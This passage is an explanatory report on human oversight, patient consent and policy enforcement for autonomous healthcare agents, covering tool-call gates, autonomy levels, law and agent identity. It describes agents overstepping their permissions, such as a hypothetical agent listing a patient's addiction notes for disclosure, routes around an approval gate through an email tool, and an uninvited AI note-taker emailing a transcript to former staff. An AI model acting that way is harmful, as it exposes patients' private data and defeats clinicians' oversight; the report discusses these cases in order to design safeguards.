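# Human oversight, patient consent and policy enforcement for autonomous healthcare agents

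## What healthcare agents do and what governs them

A healthcare agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that pursues a task in steps and acts on health data or care through software tools. A clinic might use one to look up a lab result, book a visit, send records to a specialist or prepare a prescription for a doctor to sign. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies of such systems and defined agents by how they are built, regardless of what the underlying model can do. Under this definition, a language model that answers a single medical question becomes an agent once its builders add at least one of the following: a loop in which one result shapes the next step, calls to outside tools or databases, a memory that lasts from step to step, or a division of the work among several modules.

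A healthcare agent is governed mostly by other software, and also by people. The controls are the account it runs under, the records that account can open, the patient's recorded wishes, the rules a program can check, and the clinician who signs off. None of these controls comes with the model. In a short review of clinical agents, Ardic (2026) classes human oversight as something a health service adds, not an ability of the agent.

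The best-documented routine use in 2026 is a tool that searches patient records but does not diagnose or recommend treatment. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes this tool, Scout, which Duke University's health system built for its own clinicians. A clinician types a task about one patient, and Scout searches notes, lab results and medications in several steps, then links each claim in its reply to a source in the record. Over 11 months, 2,635 people gave it 80,465 tasks, and in an earlier randomised trial it cut the time per task by 37.6%. Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan has put a general-purpose agent platform inside its closed network, but its staff are still building the connection to patient records, according to *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026).

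Plans go much further. In January 2026 ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, announced ADVOCATE, a programme to develop agents that would help heart-failure patients book appointments and would write and modify their prescriptions. A second AI system would supervise these agents. By September ARPA-H had committed up to $33.7 million for the first of the programme's four years. Xu and colleagues found that research on healthcare agents mostly used benchmarks and controlled settings, and in November Ardic still found relatively little prospective evaluation in routine practice.

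### An invented patient

Mrs. Keller, a hypothetical 71-year-old patient, has heart failure, which means her heart pumps too weakly and fluid collects in her legs and lungs. She takes a diuretic, which makes her kidneys shed fluid, and other drugs whose doses have not changed in a year. Her clinic's agent can do five things for her.

| Action | What the software does | What a mistake could cause |
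|---|---|---|
| 1. Read her lab results | Reads the record | An old or misread value feeds every later step |
| 2. Book a heart scan at an outside clinic | Creates an appointment | A wasted slot or a late scan; staff can usually rebook |
| 3. Send that clinic her records | Reads documents, then transmits them | A disclosure that nobody can take back |
| 4. Renew a stable drug | Creates a medication order | She keeps taking a drug that she should have stopped |
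| 5. Raise her diuretic dose | Creates a medication order | Dehydration, kidney injury or a dangerous potassium level |

Her record also holds notes from treatment for addiction. She does not want them shared.

### The loop

An agent works in a loop. The model chooses a tool call (a single request to other software, such as one to read a lab result), the software runs it and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Any plan is text the model produces along the way, and it can change after any result.

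*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) defines the cycle formally because the benchmark has to grade it. It contains 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists, and each task runs in its own isolated record system. The model has 14 tools and receives an instruction *I*, which states its role, the patient, the date and what it must deliver. At turn *t*, it chooses a call *a(t)* based on *I* and all earlier results, *o(1)* to *o(t−1)*. The software runs the call, adds the result *o(t)* to the history and sets the record's next state, *s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t))*. Only a write changes the state. The cycle ends when the model gives a final response or reaches a limit on steps.

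The model has only the parts of the record that its own calls have fetched. If the agent never requests Mrs. Keller's latest kidney results, it can propose a higher diuretic dose without taking them into account. The model reads and changes the record only by producing structured requests that separate software carries out, so a health service can check those requests before they run.

The cycle can run for a long time; tasks in *PhysicianBench* took 27 tool calls on average. GPT-5.5, the best of the 12 models that Liu and colleagues tested in the spring of 2026, completed 46% of tasks on a single attempt but only 28% on all three attempts. So about 18 of those 46 points came from tasks that the agent completed on one run and failed on another, with the same patient and instruction. Newer models may well score higher, but the gap between the two figures is a reason not to infer much from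 one good demonstration.

### How the agent reaches the record

The electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a health service keeps patient records and orders. Other programs usually reach it through FHIR, which its developer, HL7, describes as a standard for exchanging healthcare information electronically. FHIR divides a record into resources with set formats. A lab result is an Observation, a drug order is a MedicationRequest, and a DocumentReference points to a clinical note. Programs handle these with four web commands, which the National Library of Medicine's *Health Data Standards and Terminologies A Tutorial* lists as GET (read), POST (create), PUT (update) and DELETE (remove). When a patient opens a phone app to see her medications, the app sends a GET request with her patient number. An agent sends much the same request to read that list.

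This split between reading and writing is a useful basis for safeguards, but it misclassifies two of Mrs. Keller's five actions. Sending her records to the outside clinic changes nothing in her own record, so by that measure it is as harmless as a read, yet it is the one action that nobody can reverse. Renewing a stable drug and raising the diuretic dose both create a MedicationRequest, so a permission to "create medication orders" covers both. Only a check of the drug and dose inside the request can distinguish them.

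The model often reaches FHIR through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 for connecting AI systems to tools. The application that contains the model runs a client, which connects to servers that offer tools. Each tool has a name, a description and an input format. The client fetches the list of tools, the model selects one, the client sends the call with its arguments, and the server returns a result. In a hospital, the server can translate these calls into FHIR requests, so a call to a lab results tool becomes a GET request for Observations. The US government's guide *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT* describes this arrangement, including a version in which the agent may propose an order that a person must still sign. The guide adds that standards for identity, authorisation and delegation are still evolving.

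A clinic that knows an agent "supports MCP" knows how the agent connects, but not who can stop it. The July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), has the model discover and invoke tools automatically. It says that a person "SHOULD" always be able to deny a call, which is a recommendation, and it mandates no particular way of involving the user. It requires servers to have proper access controls but does not ensure that they do. Two months earlier, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security guide from the US National Security Agency, reported that many implementations omit authentication entirely and that many keep minimal logs or none. It also warned that a server the user has already approved can often gain new abilities without fresh approval, and it listed queries to health records among the sensitive uses.

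### Why an agent that acts needs other safeguards

When a program only answers questions, a clinician decides whether to act on its output. A doctor who gets a wrong summary from Scout can open the cited note and discard the summary, though the error can still do harm if she doesn't check. An agent that books appointments, sends messages and prescribes drugs acts without waiting for a clinician unless someone adds an approval step.

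Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, conclude that health services must now govern the steps an agent takes as well as its answer. Both work for health software companies, so they have an interest in the subject, but their argument holds regardless. In their example of a colonoscopy referral, a writing assistant drafts a message about scheduling. An agent could find the eligible patient, check her details, contact her, offer times, book one and trigger the preparation instructions, and no person would see any of it unless the agent flagged a problem. They also ask who is responsible when an agent requests an insurer's approval for treatment, nobody reviews the request and a denial arrives a week later, and whether the care team would hear of the denial in time.

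An agent can also reach a correct result through improper steps. Suppose it books the right scan for Mrs. Keller on a suitable day but opens her addiction notes, which it does not need for the booking. A test that checks only the appointment would pass the agent.

Roberts and Kowalczyk argue that the log becomes the means of supervision because an agent acts faster than anyone can watch. This seems only half right, because a log lets people reconstruct what happened and correct the next case but does not stop a wrong dose order. Some checks therefore have to happen before an action takes effect.

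### One tool call, from proposal to effect

In the third action, the agent has booked the scan and the model proposes a call to a tool that sends records, but the tool has not sent anything yet. The arguments specify Mrs. Keller, the outside clinic, a purpose ("heart scan") and a list of documents. The model has put every note from the past five years on the list, including the addiction notes.

The software that receives an agent's request first identifies the agent and whom it is working for. If the agent uses a nurse's login or shares one account with six other programs, every later check relies on the wrong identity.

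*Access limits.* The next control is a limit on which records the agent can open. Even a tool that only reads records can have faulty access limits. In early 2026, a security review found that the standalone version of Duke's Scout relied on the main record system to decide who could see which patient, and did not enforce that limit itself. Yeh and colleagues report that the team fixed this before the wider launch, and that testers who deliberately tried to extract data across patients failed. Access limits may not be enough to protect Mrs. Keller. Her own clinic may have good reason to let the agent read her addiction notes, for instance to check for drug interactions, but the right to read a note does not include the right to send it.

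A *consent record* is a structured, machine-readable statement of what a patient permits or refuses, for whom, for what purpose and until when. In hers, Mrs. Keller permits her heart records to be sent to the scanning clinic but refuses to share her addiction notes. Software checks the list of documents against both entries and finds the conflict, but only if the documents are labeled correctly. It would let through a cardiology letter that mentions her methadone in the third paragraph.

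*Policy engine.* A policy engine is software outside the language model that uses fixed rules to decide whether a proposed action may go ahead. It takes in the agent's identity, the tool, the arguments and the result of the consent check, and returns one of three decisions: allow, block or refer to a person. Here it blocks the action. The agent receives an error message and can try again with a shorter list, which is the intended use of such errors in the Model Context Protocol specification. The message needs careful wording, because "blocked: addiction notes" would put the sensitive fact into the agent's working text, and it may then end up in a letter.

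The *gate* holds the call until the engine produces a decision. It must cover every route. If the agent also has an email tool, or a password that works directly on the record system, it can send the documents without passing through the gate. The gate should also fail closed, meaning it blocks the call when the consent database does not respond.

*Human approval.* The second list contains the referral, the last scan report and recent lab results. The clinic requires a person to approve the first disclosure to any new recipient, so the gate holds the call and shows a nurse the recipient, the purpose and the documents. After she approves, the software has to send exactly the list she saw, because her approval doesn't cover any document the agent adds later.

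The gate releases the call and the documents go out. The log should record both proposals, the rule that blocked the first one, the version of that rule, the nurse's name and the documents sent. The blocked attempt may be the most useful entry, because it shows that the agent tends to send too much. People also need a reason to trust the log. Duke's reviewers asked for audit logs that others could verify independently, and the Scout team responded by sending prompts and responses to the health system's separate logging software.

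Reading a lab result passes the same checks in a moment and doesn't need a nurse. The clinic decides in advance the autonomy level of each kind of action, which is how far the agent may go without a person.

### A published map of the parts

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) arranges most of these parts into five layers, together called Unified Agent Lifecycle Management. The framework is meant for a hospital where different departments have bought many agents, with unclear owners and permissions that outlast the original project.

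The first layer is a registry that lists every agent with its digital identity, its permitted scope of practice and the person or unit accountable for it. The second handles conflicts between agents. If a scheduling agent picks the cheapest scan slot for Mrs. Keller and the heart-failure agent picks the earliest, this layer ranks clinical outcomes above administrative cost. The third limits what patient information agents can retrieve and store, and for how long. The fourth contains the policy engine, supervisory agents that monitor the others, and a kill switch. The fifth retires each agent on its expiry date, when the software revokes its credentials and keeps its decision logs.

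Mrs. Keller's tool call involves the first, third and fourth layers. The second and fifth cover matters that can't be seen from within a single call. The fifth is easy to neglect because an unused agent causes no trouble until somebody finds its password. Prakash and colleagues also suggest measures, without target values, that a hospital could compute from its own logs, such as the share of tool calls with a recorded policy decision and policy version, the median time to revoke a retired agent's credentials, and the number of agents running without an owner.

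The layer descriptions do not mention patient consent, and they mention clinician approval only in passing, as something the fourth layer should enforce for drug changes. A hospital could therefore satisfy all five layers and still send the addiction notes.

The proposal is also a design that no hospital has run in a reported trial. Prakash and colleagues built it from a rapid reading of standards and research, then tried out the draft in informal conversations with healthcare IT and security leaders. The team expects central control to add delay and create single points of failure, and leaves clinical disagreements between agents to human judgment.

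## Deciding which actions an agent may take alone

Mrs. Keller's clinic lets its agent read lab results unaided but has a nurse approve the first disclosure to any new recipient. Someone has to decide how much autonomy to allow for everything the agent can do, and health services have little guidance. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) lists unclear autonomy thresholds and escalation rules among the gaps in how hospitals and regulators govern agents. Five months later, Liu and Liu (2026) proposed their own thresholds in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, which sets out five autonomy levels for clinical software. It is a viewpoint article, with an argument and sample classifications but no trial.

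Each level applies to a specific task and action within a particular workflow, not to the agent as a whole. If Mrs. Keller's clinic rated the whole agent as fit to create medication orders alone, the agent could set her diuretic dose as well as handle her routine renewals. The workflow matters because a renewal that waits in a doctor's inbox carries less risk than one sent straight to a pharmacy.

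### The five levels

| Level | Name | What it could mean for Mrs. Keller |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The agent shows her latest potassium result |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It suggests a higher diuretic dose, and her doctor writes any order herself |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the order, which goes nowhere until her doctor approves it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It renews a stable drug within set limits, and nobody approves that renewal |
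| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It runs her treatment for months and changes the plan as she responds |

Liu and Liu treat two of the steps between levels as especially important. They call the step from A1 to A2 the action-enablement boundary, because A2 is the first level at which the software prepares something a computer can execute. At A1 the doctor has to enter the drug and dose, which gives her a chance to notice that the dose looks wrong. At A2 the order is complete and one click releases it. They therefore require authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed, specific to the case and given before release. A button that shows the doctor a dose without the kidney results behind it would not meet that standard, nor would a blanket approval of this week's renewals.

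The step from A2 to A3 is the delegation boundary, beyond which a doctor no longer approves each case. She may have signed a protocol in January that covers a renewal in June, but she has not looked at the June renewal. Some products blur this boundary by giving the doctor half an hour to cancel an order before it goes out. This arrangement belongs at A3, regardless of the vendor's label, because the order takes effect if she is with another patient and does nothing.

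The level therefore depends only on who has the authority to execute the action and whether a person authorises each case. Liu and Liu also describe a system by its influence on the decision, how far its activity extends in time, and how freely it can alter its own scope, but these properties do not change its level. An agent that answers one renewal request and an agent that monitors a patient for six months and decides when to renew could both be at A3, but a clinic would have far more to supervise with the second.

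Other scales divide autonomy differently. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* runs from L0 to L5 and places the change from advice to delegated execution at Level 3. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026) makes a single distinction between a system that suggests an action and one that executes it, for example by posting a message to a patient's portal or updating a medication list. Because the scales differ, a buyer whose vendor describes a system as "level 3" should ask what steps come between the model's proposal and its effect on the patient, and who sees those steps.

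### From a task to a level

The procedure below combines Liu and Liu's scheme with criteria from other work on clinical agents.

1. Name the task, the action and the workflow. "Renew a stable drug by sending an order straight to the pharmacy" is specific enough to classify, and "manage medications" is not.
2. Work out the level at which the pair would run as built, from who executes it and whether anyone authorises the case.
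3. Check whether the law reserves the action to a licensed person or treats the software as a medical device.
4. Take a credible error and follow it through. Ask whether staff could undo it, how badly it could hurt the patient, how long it would go unnoticed, and whether a clinician could have checked the action in time. The answers set a ceiling.
5. Look at the evidence for this pair in this clinic. Weak evidence keeps the agent below the ceiling.
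6. Write the permission down, set the gate to match it, and decide in advance what will lower it.

The fourth step requires the most judgment. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, limits an agent's authority according to how reversible and consequential the action is, and argues that human oversight matters most before an irreversible or high-consequence action. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* applies a similar idea to kidney care. Under its approach, an agent may monitor lab values or spot missing tests automatically, while other actions need a clinician's confirmation or go to someone more senior. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* treats autonomy and impact as separate scales, since two tools with equal autonomy can differ greatly in what they affect. Its example compares an internal administrative summary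 with an explanation of consent written for a trial participant.

An agent's good performance cannot make up for an error that nobody can repair. Liu and Liu (2026) argue in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, a paper on robots and other physical systems, that a system must be competent, but that its authority is also limited by whether people can recover from its credible failures. A failure is recoverable if people can detect it, interrupt it, and reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and if its consequences stay within bounds. When an action fails these criteria, the hospital restricts it, redesigns it or refuses it. Liu and Liu wrote the criteria for machines that move patients, and nobody has tested them even there, but the criteria also fit the disclosure of records well. An agent that picks the right documents 999 times in 1,000 still can't take back the wrong set once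 it has shared it. The clinic could redesign the action by giving the scanning clinic a view of three documents that expires after a week. If someone read the wrong note, this would not undo it, but it would limit how far the note spreads.

The time it takes to notice an error deserves more attention than it usually gets, because errors accumulate until someone notices them. If an agent renews 200 prescriptions a week, gets 1% of them wrong, and staff discover each mistake at a check-up eight weeks later, about 16 patients are taking the wrong treatment at any one time (200 × 0.01 × 8). If an agent makes 200 bookings a week with the same error rate, but staff discover each mistake in two days, fewer than one is uncorrected at any one time, on average.

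A cautious clinic could settle on these levels for Mrs. Keller:

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Serious harm | Time to notice | Can a clinician check first? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read lab results | Nothing to undo | Depends on the next step | Short, if a clinician sees the result | Rarely worth it | A0 |
| 2. Book the scan | Usually | A late diagnosis | Days | Yes, with little gain | A3 |
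| 3. Send records | No | Exposure of her addiction treatment | Possibly never | Yes, the scan is days away | A2 |
| 4. Renew a stable drug | The order, but not doses taken | Injury from a drug she should have stopped | Weeks or months | Usually | A2, perhaps A3 later |
| 5. Raise the diuretic dose | Only in part | Kidney injury, dangerous potassium level | Days, less with a blood test | Yes, if someone is on call | A2 at most |

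The agent can read lab results without asking anyone and stay at A0, as long as the result goes to a clinician who decides what to do with it. If the agent uses the result to renew a drug on its own, the reading becomes part of that A3 action, and the clinic needs a rule about how old the result may be.

Booking reaches A3 only because a doctor has already ordered the scan. Deciding whether Mrs. Keller needs one is a different task. The clinic should also watch for bookings that fail silently, since a missing appointment is less likely to prompt a phone call than a wrong one.

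Renewal is the hardest of the five to place. The dose is meant to stay the same, most renewals are routine, and a delay could leave the patient without tablets. But an error could last for months, and a renewal can change the dose by accident. If the agent creates a new order and leaves the old one active, the patient may end up with two bottles and take twice the dose. The clinic could start at A2 and count how often doctors alter or reject what the agent prepares. For the diuretic, even A2 depends on the doctor having the latest kidney results and time to read them. Otherwise A1 is safer, because the doctor then has to work out the dose herself.

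If an action looks safe on one factor and risky on another, the risky factor should usually determine whether the agent may take it alone. A clinic that averaged the two could let an agent take an easily reversed action alone even though nobody would notice that it needed reversing.

### Scope of practice and safety case

Health services already write down what a nurse or pharmacist may do and under what conditions. Liu and Liu adapt this practice into an *automation scope of practice*, which records an agent's permissions and operating conditions. A useful entry has to be narrow. Mrs. Keller's clinic might let the agent renew any drug on a named list for up to 90 days at an unchanged dose, provided that the dose has been stable for a year, her kidney and potassium results are in range and less than three months old, and she has not been in hospital since her last review. Any other renewal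 would go to a doctor. These figures are invented, and the clinic's own doctors would have to choose the real ones. Software can check each condition against a field in the record, whereas a rule such as "renew when clinically appropriate" would leave the decision to the model.

The entry should also state the outside conditions the permission depends on. For renewals, these are a working lab feed, a clinician who can take the cases the agent passes on, and no other program changing the same medication list.

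The second document is an *autonomy safety case*. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Liu and Liu's version links each grant of authority to evidence from the deployment and to the risks that remain. That evidence could come from shadow mode, a trial in which the agent works on real cases but the software records its actions instead of carrying them out. A benchmark result would not be enough, because it comes from other patients and another record system.

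If doctors review 500 shadow renewals and find no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (3 in 500) at 95% confidence, by the statistical rule of three. At 200 renewals a week, that would be roughly one serious error every week. The safety case should state this upper limit and explain why the clinic accepts it or what would catch the errors. It should also name the failures that the trial could not reveal, such as a specialist's letter that stops a drug while the medication list still shows it as active.

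Authority also has to be easy to take away. Liu and Liu propose that a health service withhold, downgrade or suspend an action when the conditions that support it fail. If the lab feed goes down, the agent withholds renewals. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, renewals drop from A3 to A2 until the clinic has repeated its tests. If a pharmacist finds duplicate orders, the clinic suspends the action for every patient while it looks for the cause.

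All this takes staff time, and it is not yet clear that it works. Liu and Liu classified documented systems and used invented scenarios to illustrate the reasoning, but they state that this does not establish that delegated action is safe. They call for independent tests of whether different people assign the same level to the same system, how much work the scheme creates and how it affects care. Testing agreement seems most urgent, because two hospitals that assign the same renewal agent to different levels will apply different checks to it.

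### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The article does not generally require a person to approve each case, so an A3 action could comply if someone can watch it and intervene.

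An agent's purpose determines whether the article covers it. The high-risk group includes medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale, and listed uses such as emergency triage. An agent that only books scans probably falls outside this group. As adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2026 as the start date for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A health service should confirm with its lawyers which dates are in force.

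In the United States, the most important distinction is between decision support and a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Among other conditions, the software must make its recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for them independently and not rely mainly on the software. Software for administrative work such as scheduling has its own exemption. An agent that suggests a diuretic dose to Mrs. Keller's doctor and shows its reasons might qualify as decision support. An agent that changes the dose itself makes no recommendation to a professional, so it can't use the decision-support exemption. A2 falls between these two cases, and whether it qualifies depends largely on whether the doctor can check the reasoning before she clicks.

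State law also limits who may decide. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to make any decision to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. This mainly restricts insurers' agents, which may not refuse coverage alone, while a clinic's agent may still request it. Federal law lets pharmacists dispense prescription medicines only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer them, and the states grant those licences. A clinic that wants its agent to renew prescriptions at A3 therefore needs a legal basis as well as a good safety record.

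Utah has gone furthest in defining oversight, and it already lets one company's system renew prescriptions under a temporary agreement with the state. In November 2026 its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published draft language for a bill, which is open for comment and has no legal force. *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), a blog post on clinical AI policy, describes the draft in detail. The draft divides systems into three classes. An assistive system, which corresponds roughly to A0 through A2, takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's decision. A directive system follows a written protocol approved in advance and can act before anyone reviews the case. An integrated autonomous system can make diagnoses, give treatment or write prescriptions even though no clinician meaningfully reviews its work. Directive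 and integrated autonomous systems would both need a temporary agreement with the state.

For a review to be meaningful under the draft, a licensed provider must judge each output for the patient concerned before that patient receives it, and must be free to change or reject it. As Nonalgorithmic reports, the office lists five arrangements that would not count:

- spot checks that cover some outputs and skip the rest
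- review that starts only once the patient already has the result
- a sign-off that shows no more than that the software worked or the paperwork was filled in
- a default under which the output takes effect if the clinician does nothing
- review by a clinician who is overloaded, rushed or missing the facts needed to judge the case

The last item would strengthen the delegation boundary. If a doctor had to approve 300 renewals in an hour, the system would no longer count as assistive under this draft, even though the doctor nominally authorised each one. Understaffing at a hospital could therefore change the system's legal class even if the software stayed the same.

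The draft would also require hospitals to record, for every AI tool, its version, its class, which patients it is used for, who may act on its output, when a clinician must review that output, who is told about failures and who is legally responsible for them. This record is close to a scope of practice, and the state would enforce it through the hospital's licence.

Liability would change with the class. According to Nonalgorithmic, a clinician who acts on a wrong output would be presumed to have met the standard of care, unless the system showed something that could reasonably have revealed the error. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer. For a system that acts before review, a patient could sue anyone who controls it as if they were a health care provider, and could recover the full amount from any one of them. Control includes the "practical ability" to configure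 or disable the system, so a clinic that writes its own renewal rules may well have control.

Federal policy is moving the other way. On December 28, 2026, a new rule will end the requirement that certified record systems disclose how a predictive tool was built and how it performs. A hospital that wants this information for a safety case may then have to secure it by contract. Senator Bill Cassidy has drafted a bill under which Medicare would try out payments for AI systems that carry out clinical tasks autonomously.

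### How far autonomy should go

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, published a governance framework for agents in October 2026. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework allows an agent to perform clinical functions only if evidence supports it and its performance stays high. Four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does. This fits well with assigning levels to each pair of task and action, because evidence about renewals supports authority only over renewals. The standard is also demanding at present, given how little prospective evaluation Ardic found.

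The AMA has set limits that do not depend on evidence. In August it insisted that humans must stay in the loop and that AI cannot replace doctors (Axios, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). It has since adopted a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence (AMA, *Who can be licensed as a physician?*). These positions are compatible with the October framework if an agent earns permission to perform single tasks and a doctor remains responsible for the patient. They would conflict with it if an agent someday managed a whole condition better than doctors do, and the AMA has an obvious professional interest in how that conflict would be resolved. The AMA has separately proposed splitting liability among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, 2026). The proposal also targets indemnification clauses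 in vendors' contracts, which can shift the cost of a failure from one party to another.

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wants states to license companies that deliver care through AI, including AI that diagnoses and prescribes without supervision of each case. Under its model bill, described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a new company would get a provisional licence for two years and a full one once its performance matched "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state did not decide within 90 days, the company would get the provisional licence automatically, based on its own sworn statement. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa. The bill recognises a provider–patient relationship when a patient relies on such a service, which would give patients a company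 to hold responsible. But the automatic licence would give a company authority to act before anyone outside it had checked the evidence, whereas the AMA wants the evidence checked first.

The best argument for autonomy is the shortage of clinicians. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) describes health systems with ageing populations, more chronic illness and too few staff, and notes that policymakers increasingly look to AI for relief. ARPA-H's ADVOCATE programme, which plans agents that modify heart-failure prescriptions, is one attempt to provide it. An A2 agent can prepare an order but still needs a doctor to approve it. If Mrs. Keller's tablets run out on Friday and nobody can approve a renewal until Tuesday, the agent should be compared with four days without her drug. That is a good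 argument for A3 renewals where such gaps are common. It is weaker for the diuretic, because delegated dose changes rely on staff to catch harm, and a clinic with no one to approve a change probably has no one to notice dehydration either.

Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional and hold that A1 or A2 may remain the right level. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* similarly advises against fully autonomous action for critical tasks. This seems right for Mrs. Keller's diuretic, since dose changes are infrequent and a minute of a doctor's time matters far less than a kidney injury. It is less clearly right for thousands of routine renewals, because careful review of each one may use up the time the agent was meant to free. Whether to require review depends on how many errors reviewers catch at the pace they work, which a clinic can measure before it decides.

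Between November 2025 and February 2026, Mache and colleagues interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany by video, for 30 to 45 minutes each. They looked for people with varied jobs, experience and familiarity with AI. They gave everyone the same short introduction to AI agents, asked open questions, and grouped the answers into themes. The participants had volunteered and were mostly imagining systems they had never used. The study can therefore show which limits clinicians think of, but not how many clinicians want them or whether they would work.

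Participants generally found it more feasible to delegate scheduling, documentation and coordination than clinical work that involves uncertainty, risk or professional judgment. They wanted their organisations to specify which activities an agent may perform alone, which need approval and when a human must intervene. One physician asked for a clear boundary around "what must always stay human". Participants also wanted to be able to trace what an agent had done. One nurse welcomed automatic coordination but wanted to know what the system had changed, especially where it affected a patient. Another nurse wanted to know what she could do if she disagreed.

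Few of them expected the work to disappear. "It just shifts," one nurse said, from doing tasks to monitoring the system, and another worried about never being able to switch off from work while an agent ran in the background. Doctors and nurses expected to remain responsible for actions they had not taken. A clinic that moves renewals to A3 should therefore name a person to monitor them, give that person paid time to do it, and state in writing who is responsible for a renewal that no clinician saw.

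## Giving the agent an identity and limited access to records

A permission such as "renew a drug on this list for up to 90 days" works only if the record system can tell which agent is making a request and refuse any request the permission doesn't cover. Most of the work needed for this comes before the agent's first tool call, starting with finding out which agents are already running.

### Finding every agent

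Many health services do not have a complete list of the agents they use. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 officials responsible for security and AI strategy in healthcare, in which 28% of organisations had agents in routine use and another 44% were testing them. *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) reports from the same survey that nearly three-quarters of organisations deploy AI tools or agents without formal approval at least sometimes, and that only 17% of executives think their existing identity management will be adequate without changes. The survey was conducted for Imprivata, a digital security company with an interest in such results, and the question about approval combined agents with simpler tools. The results suggest that unapproved AI is common, but they do not show how much of it can open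 patient records.

*Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how such software got into an Ontario hospital's online meeting about liver patients in September 2024. Nobody in the meeting had invited the software, an AI note-taker. It joined through the personal calendar of a physician who had left 15 months earlier but was still on the recurring invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the transcript to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The note-taker was much simpler than Mrs. Keller's agent because it could only listen and send email, but neither would have appeared on a list of software the hospital had bought.

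A clinic therefore has to look for traces of agents in the record system's list of connected apps, in sign-ins at odd hours or at a speed no person could manage, in network traffic to AI companies, and in email and calendar add-ons. It should also ask staff about unapproved agents and make it safe for them to answer. Someone who connected one probably wanted help with a tedious job, and if the clinic only punishes them, the next agent will be harder to find.

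### An account, an owner and a person to act for

Each agent on the list needs an account that no person or other program uses. If Mrs. Keller's agent runs under a nurse's login, the log records its mistakes as the nurse's, and the clinic can't block the agent without also blocking the nurse.

The entry below is invented, but it has the fields a clinic would need.

| Field | Entry for Mrs. Keller's agent |
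|---|---|
| Account | heart-agent-2 |
| Owner | Head of the heart-failure nursing team |
| Acts for | The nurse or doctor who started the task |
| May read | Lab results, medications, appointments, heart reports |
| May create | Appointments, and medication orders for a doctor to approve |
| May connect to | The record system, the model provider, the scanning clinic |
| Expires | 30 June 2027, unless the owner renews it |

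The agent's owner should be someone with the authority to switch it off. When that person leaves, the clinic has to name a new owner or suspend the agent's account.

Every request needs the "acts for" field. When a nurse asks the agent to fetch a potassium result, the record system should receive the identities of both the nurse and the agent, and allow only what both are permitted to do. A nurse without access to psychiatric notes should not be able to get them through an agent, and an agent built for heart patients should not gain a psychiatrist's access when a psychiatrist uses it.

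No finished government guide explains how to give an agent an identity and limited access to records. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues outlined a possible project at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They want access systems to distinguish agents from people and to link each agent to the user who delegated the work. Much of the draft is questions, such as how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and how to tie a person's approval to the agent that uses it. The draft drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of those comments and still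 invites more.

A clinic can meanwhile use the existing standards that Booth and colleagues list. OAuth grants permissions, SPIFFE gives running software a cryptographic identity, and SCIM automates creating and removing accounts.

### What "minimum necessary" requires

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, generally limits the use and disclosure of protected health information (PHI, health information that can be tied to a person) to the minimum necessary for the purpose. When applied to agents, this rule is less strict than a test of every tool call.

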